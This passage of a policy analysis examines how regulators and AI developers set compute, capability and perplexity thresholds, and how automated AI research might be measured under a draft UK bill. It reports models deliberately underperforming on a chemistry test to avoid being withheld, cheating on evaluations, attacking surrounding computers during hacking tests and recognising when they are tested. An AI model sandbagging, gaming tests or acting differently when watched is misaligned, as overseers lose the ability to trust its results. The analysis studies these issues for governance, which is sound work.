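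A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up, as *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested, but it would soon catch many harmless models. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a language model with only 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training it took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is where the EU's threshold would be if it were divided by three each year for three years. The model is clearly not one of the world's most advanced. Its developer used a lot of compute to train a small model for a long time, which makes it cheap to run but not as capable as a larger model trained with the same compute.

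Training compute for notable models, meanwhile, grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. After three years at that rate, the largest runs would use 64 to 125 times as much compute. A fixed threshold gets worse over time because it covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier, while efficient developers can build more capable models below it.

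A regulator that wants to catch every model with a given level of skill would have to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, while one that wants to examine only the newest and most powerful models would have to raise it as developers spend more. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because the Commission has limited staff to examine them. The threshold could also adjust automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues add that society may become better at coping with a given capability, which would be another reason to stop examining older models.

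The AI Act's wording mostly fits this second aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models of the day. The European Commission accepts that this level will rise over time, but the compute threshold has not changed since legislators agreed on it in 2023. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls it an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust for changes such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware is usually a reason to raise it, so the recital doesn't settle which way it should move.

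The Commission could change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or EU governments object. France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission's list for the year included a review of the threshold, but that work on the systemic-risk criteria was not a priority. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.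 The consolidated law of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

If the Commission raises the threshold before it improves its criteria for designation, it will rely more on designation, which it has done less to prepare.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds concede most of these problems. Heim and Koessler regard compute as an imperfect measure of risk and do not want regulators to choose safety measures based on it alone. They see it as an initial filter for selecting models to examine. Tests of the finished model would then determine what precautions it needs. If the filter selects a model that poses little risk, the developer has to do some reporting and testing, after which the regulator can leave the model alone.

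The 2023 executive order came closest to using compute this way. It required developers to tell the government about models above the compute threshold but did not limit what they could do with them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would also use compute to decide which models the government examines, but it would make developers hand over their most valuable secrets before anyone had evidence of danger, which is a heavy burden if the model turns out to be safe.

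The EU also uses compute as a filter, but a model that crosses the threshold is subject to the full set of systemic-risk duties unless its developer wins an exemption. These duties go beyond testing to include cybersecurity and risk reduction. Developers' right to contest the classification makes this easier to defend, but as more models cross the threshold without being near the frontier, the Commission will have to rule more often on cases the Act treats as exceptions.

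California uses training compute to determine which developers its law covers, but leaves most of the examination of models to those developers. Large developers must explain how they assess whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe and publish summaries of those assessments' results. The state doesn't set the capability thresholds or require an independent audit. A developer whose model is plainly harmless can say so in its report, but remains subject to the law.

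The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody runs the later tests on them. More dangerous models will be missed this way if efficient training and distillation keep spreading. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker objected more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changeable for fixed thresholds to work.

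There is still a good case for keeping compute as one of several triggers. Companies have so far tended to use efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to cut their budgets, so frontier developers are likely to have at least one model above the threshold. A regulator can therefore use the threshold to identify which companies to watch, even when compute is a poor way to rank their models. The threshold is much less useful for finding a company that reaches the same capabilities a year or two later with far less compute.

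Researchers advising the EU have proposed two additional triggers. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining a model's scores on benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, then comparing the result with that of a reference model the regulator chooses. This would catch a model like R1 however little compute its developer had used. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose a trigger based on reach, or how widely people use a model. This could identify a moderately capable model that could cause widespread harm because many people depend on it.

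Neither user counts nor benchmark scores can replace compute as a trigger at the planning stage, because a regulator can count users only after release and run benchmarks only once there is a model to test. A developer could also train a model to score badly, whereas electricity use is harder to fake. The EU's designation route could use all three kinds of evidence, but for a model below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission or its scientific panel would first have to notice that the model deserved attention.

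## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A regulator can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but somebody still has to decide what to test them for and which results should trigger precautions. So far AI developers have mostly decided this themselves, in documents they call safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish one, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, describes what one should contain.

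### From a feared outcome to a test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it can measure the capability and identify a plausible path from it to such harm. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement currently qualify.

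For biological weapons, OpenAI gets from the fear to a test and a response in five steps:

1. *Threat model*: terrorists without a government behind them use a known pathogen.
2. *Required capability*: an AI model helps a novice, somebody with only basic technical training, to create it.
3. *Threshold*: the model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if its help is meaningful compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021.
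4. *Earlier warning*: automated tests cover five stages of an attack (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release). OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, and a model that reaches them may have High capability.
5. *Safeguard*: OpenAI must secure the model against theft, and protect it against misuse before releasing it.

Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs automated test scores with other evidence to assess whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model. It then advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. Clause 13 of the UK bill also treats test results as evidence rather than proof, but OpenAI's framework lets the company judge its own models.

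The fixed 2021 baseline is sensible. If OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was already available, including last year's models, each might add only a little and none would ever cross the threshold. But the baseline becomes harder to test against each year, because researchers can't easily give volunteers the internet of 2021.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
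| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| Main consequence | Safeguards before release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

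Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in its third version. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help more capable groups make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. The policy relies heavily on regular risk reports and provides for outside review. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research after readers pointed out unclear wording.

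Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds *critical capability levels* and sets a lower "alert threshold" for its early warning tests. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for hacking without reaching the critical level. In response, it tested more often and sped up work on safeguards. These steps placed little burden on the company and are what an early warning is meant to prompt.

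Developers who sign the EU's code must define *systemic risk tiers* in terms of capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. Requiring an unreached tier is useful because a framework can otherwise run out of thresholds. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is the highest level in the *Preparedness Framework*.

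The code also limits developers' freedom to choose what to measure. OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. But the code requires every signatory to cover four named risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets European and Californian requirements, therefore has risk tiers for manipulation.

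A developer's response to reaching a threshold can depend on its competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own. Before doing so, it must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on competitors. A law that bound every developer would remove most of the reason for such clauses.

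### Tripwires, precursors and key risk indicators

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described the general approach in two papers for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* proposes that developers promise to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain capability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* suggests which capabilities should trigger such promises, such as advising a non-expert on making a weapon of mass destruction.

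Karnofsky also wanted each tripwire to have a *limit eval*, the hardest and most realistic test possible. For example, the test might have a model guide an amateur through all of a safe task that is as difficult as producing a biological weapon. If the amateur failed even with the model's help, the developer would have good evidence that the model was below the tripwire. Developers readily adopted the if-then form, but they rely mostly on automated tests and have run few limit evals, which are slow and expensive.

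Pistillo and Stix wanted earlier warnings, based on the "but for" skills that a dangerous action requires. Developers have adopted this only in part. Indicative and alert thresholds are usually scores on a test of the dangerous skill itself, so they give warning of that skill without measuring its prerequisites. OpenAI's *research categories* come closer. They include *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. OpenAI monitors this ability partly because a model that had it and could also hack might escape the company's controls.

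A third idea came from risk management in older industries such as banking, where firms track *key risk indicators*, measurements that tend to rise before losses do. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, pairs these with *key control indicators*, which measure how well safeguards work. The developer decides how much risk is tolerable, then works out how well the safeguards must perform at each level of the risk indicator to keep the remaining risk within that limit. If an unprotected model carried a 10% chance of a disaster and the tolerable chance were 1%, the safeguards would have to prevent nine disasters in ten.

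OpenAI's procedure is similar in that the company must choose an efficacy threshold for every safeguard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI announced the result without stating a threshold, so outsiders can see that the safeguard improved but can't tell whether it is good enough.

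### One chain, from single skills to a whole attack

An attack on a company's network shows why good precursors are hard to choose. The attacker has to map the network, find a weak point, get in, obtain passwords or extra privileges, move from one machine to the next, and take control of anything worth stealing. An AI system doing all this alone must also keep track of its plan for hours.

Most of the skills an AI needs for an unsupervised cyberattack are also common in legitimate work. Mapping the network is close to necessary, but every network administrator does it, so a rule based on it would catch ordinary software. Keeping track of a long plan is necessary, but nearly everything else people want from AI agents requires it too. Writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for an unknown flaw is a much clearer sign of an attack, but an attacker with a stolen password doesn't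 need one.

Success at each step can also be a misleading guide to success at the whole attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is *p*^32:

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A developer who tested only whole attacks would see almost no successes until the model could complete about 90% of individual steps. After that, a few more percentage points at each step would take the model from rarely completing an attack to usually completing it. Tests of single steps would give earlier warning, but only if the developer acted on them while complete attacks still looked almost impossible. Retries can also raise the success rate greatly without any gain in skill, if the user pays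 to run the model for longer. If a model that succeeds at 90% of steps could try every step twice, and its attempts were independent, it would get through each step 99% of the time and complete 72% of its attacks.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a test of this kind, a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model averaged 16 and never finished. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. Under the simple model above, that change would require the success rate at each step to rise from about 96% to 98%. The results show that an AI model can complete the whole chain, though ten attempts are too few to establish that the overall success rate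 doubled.

No staff defended the simulated network, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model, so the test is weaker evidence of what the model could do against well-guarded companies. Passing a test shows that a model can do the tasks in it, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or instructions. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

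### How well the indicators perform

In biology, AI models' scores on automated tests seem to have risen before the danger did. Models did very well on written questions about laboratory work, which suggested that they could help novices do it. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their study is probably the closest thing so far to one of Karnofsky's limit evals. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

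Those percentages correspond to four people and five, so the trial provides little evidence about the complete sequence. The results for individual tasks are more informative. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and when the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, or from a small hindrance to more than a doubling. The models did not give novices the skills of virologists, but the result doesn't settle whether their help was "meaningful". The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and developers had released better models by the time the results came out in February 2026.

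How testers score the results can matter as much as what the model does. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In June 2026 METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust. If a law set a threshold at 40 hours, the same answers could put the model on either side of it. It is reasonable to count cheating as failure, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. There is also a reasonable argument for counting it as success, since finding the flaw may have taken considerable skill, and a regulator worried about hacking should probably want to know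 about that.

Models can also notice that somebody is testing them. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 model found a document indicating that the company would not release a model that scored above 50% on a chemistry test. Without anyone asking it to, the model reasoned that it should get some answers wrong on purpose. Models, as well as developers, may therefore try to game a threshold.

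The researchers then trained o3 to avoid such covert behaviour, and its rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it was probably in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model believes that nobody is checking. More recently, OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking tasks along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding computers instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, but Astra's result could mean either that it is well behaved or that it recognised the trap.

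OpenAI's approach to models that deliberately underperform on tests, known as *sandbagging*, is to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. The second option is always available, but it bases the limit on judgement instead of test results.

Even an honest, well-scored test is useful only for a short time. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but that can't explain much of the difference. A regulator who checked once a year could have seen a score near the bottom of the scale and then one near the top. Once models solve nearly all the problems, the benchmark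 *saturates* and can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't saturate so quickly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by *perplexity* and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Its logarithm is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 45%, its log-perplexity would be −ln(0.45), or about 0.80.

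Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives some of the scores OpenAI measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Skill at hacking and mathematics rose sharply in models scoring below 0.80, and models scoring around 0.76 began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

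Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would still apply to a developer that reached the same score with less compute. But OpenAI's proposal covers only pre-training, so a perplexity limit would have missed the progress OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the two models had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of that progress came from training after pre-training.

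Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, and −ln(*p*) adds up to 200 over the page for both. If one company's software divides the page into 250 tokens, its model scores 200 / 250 = 0.80. If another company's software divides it into 200 longer tokens, its model scores 1.00 and looks as weak as GPT-3.5. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but a company whose training data happened to resemble the test text would still have an advantage.

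The greater difficulty is choosing the limit. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. The connection between a score of 0.80 and hacking is visible only in hindsight, so a regulator who wanted to stop just before the next dangerous skill appeared would have to guess its score. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki proposed neither an initial limit nor a date.

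NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a company statement of 30 November in which OpenAI suggests combining perplexity with other evaluations and letting developers pass successive thresholds once they have shown that their safeguards are adequate. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that on the same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would set mandatory safety thresholds, require independent tests and let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic prefers tests of particular capabilities to perplexity, but according to Don't Worry About the Vase it has not named a specific measure.

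### "Cannot rule out"

If every measure is unreliable, a developer can require stronger protections once it is no longer confident that a model is safe, without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out.

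On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It based this on a few days of preliminary test results and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent.

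Better evidence followed within weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the flaws in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Working with experts, Astra then broke out of a well-protected web browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

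The definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and the examples OpenAI described involved browser software and an operating system. Someone had to judge that a model able to defeat these could defeat many others. That judgment seems fair, but no score could have replaced it, and OpenAI would have learned much less if it had stopped at the perfect result on ExploitBench.

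The case for acting in August depends on how the cost of unnecessary precautions compares with the harm from failing to take necessary ones. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *C* the cost of precautions, and *H* the harm they would prevent if it is. Precautions are worthwhile when *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*H*. If the harm is 50 times the cost, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 2%, long before it could prove that the model is dangerous.

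Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a poor test may not excuse a developer from taking precautions. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and its test flags 80% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones. If the test flags the model, the probability rises to 18%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 3.6%, which is still above the 2% threshold. The developer should therefore take precautions whatever the result, unless it can develop a better test. This puts the burden of bad measurement on the developer, who is in the best position to improve it. If the rule required proof of danger instead, the developer would benefit from keeping its tests vague.

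Anthropic's decision in 2025 may well have been a false alarm, since the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial gained little from models released around the same time. If so, it did little harm. Anthropic still sold the model, with extra filters on questions about weapons and better protection against theft, and those safeguards were working before stronger models arrived.

This defence works only if the regulatory response is moderate. A ban that did half as much harm as it prevented would need a probability of 50% to justify it, and neither result of the test above is close to that. A legislature could reasonably use "cannot rule out" to require monitoring and security, but it would be a bad basis for the life sentence in the UK bill, because almost nobody can rule out that an advanced model has some dangerous skill. The trigger is also unlikely to stop applying once it has been met. As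 models improve, it will cover nearly every new one from the leading companies and become a general safety requirement for frontier models.

A developer can also weaken the response its framework requires. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it halted only the work that didn't meet its new controls. It also paused some training for two weeks, partly because other OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company would revise the framework. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and limited the model's most advanced hacking skills to selected testers. OpenAI may have been right that the new safeguards were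 good enough, but it had set the threshold, run the tests and chosen the consequence while waiting to sell the model.

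## Automated AI research as a precursor that is hard to measure

OpenAI's framework tracks AI self-improvement as well as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Self-improvement harms nobody directly, but regulators worry about it because an AI system that can do AI research may bring on every other dangerous capability sooner. If research ran three times as fast, a warning that now comes 12 months before the danger would come only four months before it. A minister would still need as long to consult experts, draft regulations and get them through Parliament.

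Human researchers could build a dangerous system without automated research, but more slowly. A ban on automated research would therefore delay such a system but not rule it out. ControlAI's draft bill calls this kind of precursor an "accelerant".

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable AI with the same computing power, and a more capable AI can help find better algorithms. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because the difficulty of finding further improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

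Suppose a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, so that it needs half the compute for the same result, while its staff and chips stay the same. If it now makes improvements more than twice as fast as before, progress will keep accelerating without any extra people or chips. If the increase is smaller, the growth rate falls. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition in terms of percentage changes, which in simpler symbols is:

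E = s + (r × c) > 1

E is the percentage change in the flow of improvements when efficiency rises by 1%. It has two parts. The first, *s*, is the direct effect of starting from better algorithms, which includes the growing difficulty of finding new ones. The second is the indirect effect through AI, which depends on *c*, how much 1% more efficiency raises AI capability, and *r*, how much 1% more capability raises the flow of improvements.

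In this invented example, the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months and E stays constant:

| E | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 months | 9.2 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 13.9 |
| 1.0 | 8 months | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.6 |

Taken literally, the last row implies infinitely many doublings within about five years, so E would have to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research much more than others, which would produce growth spurts that stall. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI lets one of them run on a tenth as much, total compute falls by 45%. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the process that AI couldn't improve. Shortages of data, or of chips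 for experiments, could also stall growth.

To estimate whether AI meets the condition today, the economists used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model released in February 2025, and a fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% a point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09), which is below the 15% threshold.

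That is below the threshold, and the staff were probably exaggerating. But both numbers are uncertain. The 15% threshold is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, and the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed. The 9% is an average, so the recent figure could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have corresponded to a 19% gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think the effect is growing.

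### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies. The best-known figure of this kind is Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's own software, which passed 80% in May 2026.

Counting code gives a routine test file the same weight as a new training method. Writing code is also only part of research, so if programming took 40% of a project's time and AI made it five times as fast, the whole project would go about 1.5 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

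Anthropic's newer R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how the work is divided between people and AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above.

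Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. It concedes that having AI judge AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The line between "close direction" and "supervision" is also unclear. If a law limited AL4 work, a company could have its staff write longer prompts and call the same work AL3.

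The effect of AI on the overall pace of research matters most to regulators, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe how fast a company would have moved without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A more than twentyfold rise in AI-led work since February can coincide with a modest gain in speed if chips or human reviewers limit the pace of research.

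Judgements about pace have also been based on weak evidence. With most tests of autonomy saturated, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR had reason to doubt self-reports, because its 2025 trial had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers who believed the tools had helped. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

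OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced on 6 September that it had reached its "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. The agents therefore completed fewer than half of all the tasks they attempted in that range without help.

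*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports an outside experiment on the quality of the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that engineering skill and scientific judgement improve separately. Counting code would measure only engineering skill.

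Better access to AI companies doesn't fully solve the measurement problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside researchers see internal evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them to avoid helping competitors. Even people who had seen the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. A regulator that could demand all the evidence might therefore still be unsure how much AI was speeding up research.

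### Applying the bill's words

ControlAI's accelerant clause covers AI research that AI systems carry out "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". The systems do not have material autonomy if a person specifies or approves the aims and methods before each material stage. The draft does not set a percentage for "a substantial extent".

| Evidence | Substantial extent? | Material autonomy? |
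|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Yes, if code is the measure | Unknown, because the figure doesn't show who chose the design |
| Claude led 26% of research and development | Arguable | Only where nobody approved the methods beforehand |
| No work at AL5 | No, if only fully independent work counts | The clause doesn't require full independence |
| OpenAI's research intern | Arguable | Doubtful, since people direct the work |
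| Kirgis and colleagues' agents | Yes, for the engineering | Depends on who approved their plans |

The 26% is the hardest figure to classify. A high-level prompt specifies the aim of a task, but the clause also covers "designs or methods", which Claude may choose later. A task falls outside the definition if a researcher approves Claude's plan before each main step, but probably falls inside if the researcher reads only the final result, even if they check it more carefully than they would have checked the plans. Depending on how staff supervise, anywhere from none to all of the 26% could count.

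Published data on supervision don't show whether people approve stages of the work in advance. Anthropic found that people intervened 3.3 times in an average internal session with its programming tool in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, but an intervention might be a correction halfway through a stage. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at once in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, while a separate system referred around 50 cases a week to people. This may be a sensible way to catch dangerous behaviour, but a monitoring program can't give the approval by a "natural person" that the draft requires.

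Prior approval would take a lot of staff time at this scale. If each of the 30,000 agents reached a material stage once a day and a person took five minutes to consider each plan, the approvals would take 2,500 hours a day. That is the working time of more than 300 people, so a company would be tempted to approve plans in bulk.

However, the percentages matter less than they seem to, because ControlAI defines the accelerant as an *objective*. The offence is engaging in activities that fit that description, so a company could break the law while AI did only 1% of its research, if it was working towards much more. OpenAI has announced that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In Britain, that announcement would be better evidence for a prosecutor than any of the figures in the table. A company that kept its plans private would be harder to prosecute, because prosecutors would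 have to rely on the figures.

### Code completion, hyperparameter search and chip design

Some ordinary tools come close to the definition. *Code completion* suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. It helps to "implement" AI systems, which is on the draft's list of activities. But it should be lawful, because the programmer has already chosen the method and accepts or rejects each suggestion. The same product may also take an instruction such as "make training faster" and work on it for hours. A company could therefore move from lawful to unlawful use without installing anything new, so an inspector would have to look at how people used the tool.

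*Hyperparameter search* is a harder case. Before training a model, researchers choose settings such as how much each batch of data should change it. For years they have used programs that try a combination of settings and use the result to pick the next one. Many of these programs would meet the draft's definition of an AI system, which covers anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. But the researcher normally fixes the range of settings and the score to maximise. A court would probably treat this as specifying the method in advance, because otherwise a routine technique in university laboratories could carry a life sentence.

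But if the search program is a language model that can also rewrite the training code, the "range" includes almost any algorithm the model can write, even though the researcher has still fixed the score. If the court accepts this as advance approval, the clause allows what it was meant to prohibit. The draft does not specify how narrow the approved range must be.

The draft lists the design of specialised AI hardware. Engineers use AI to decide where to place components on a chip, but they specify what the chip must do and check the design before manufacturing it. They could easily record an approval at each stage. Chips also take a long time to design and make, so this loop is slower than one that improves software. But the draft also lists making and testing the chips. A person could hardly approve every change made by factory software that continually adjusts its equipment. Whether such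 software is lawful would again depend on how broadly a court reads "specified".

### Proposals to measure it

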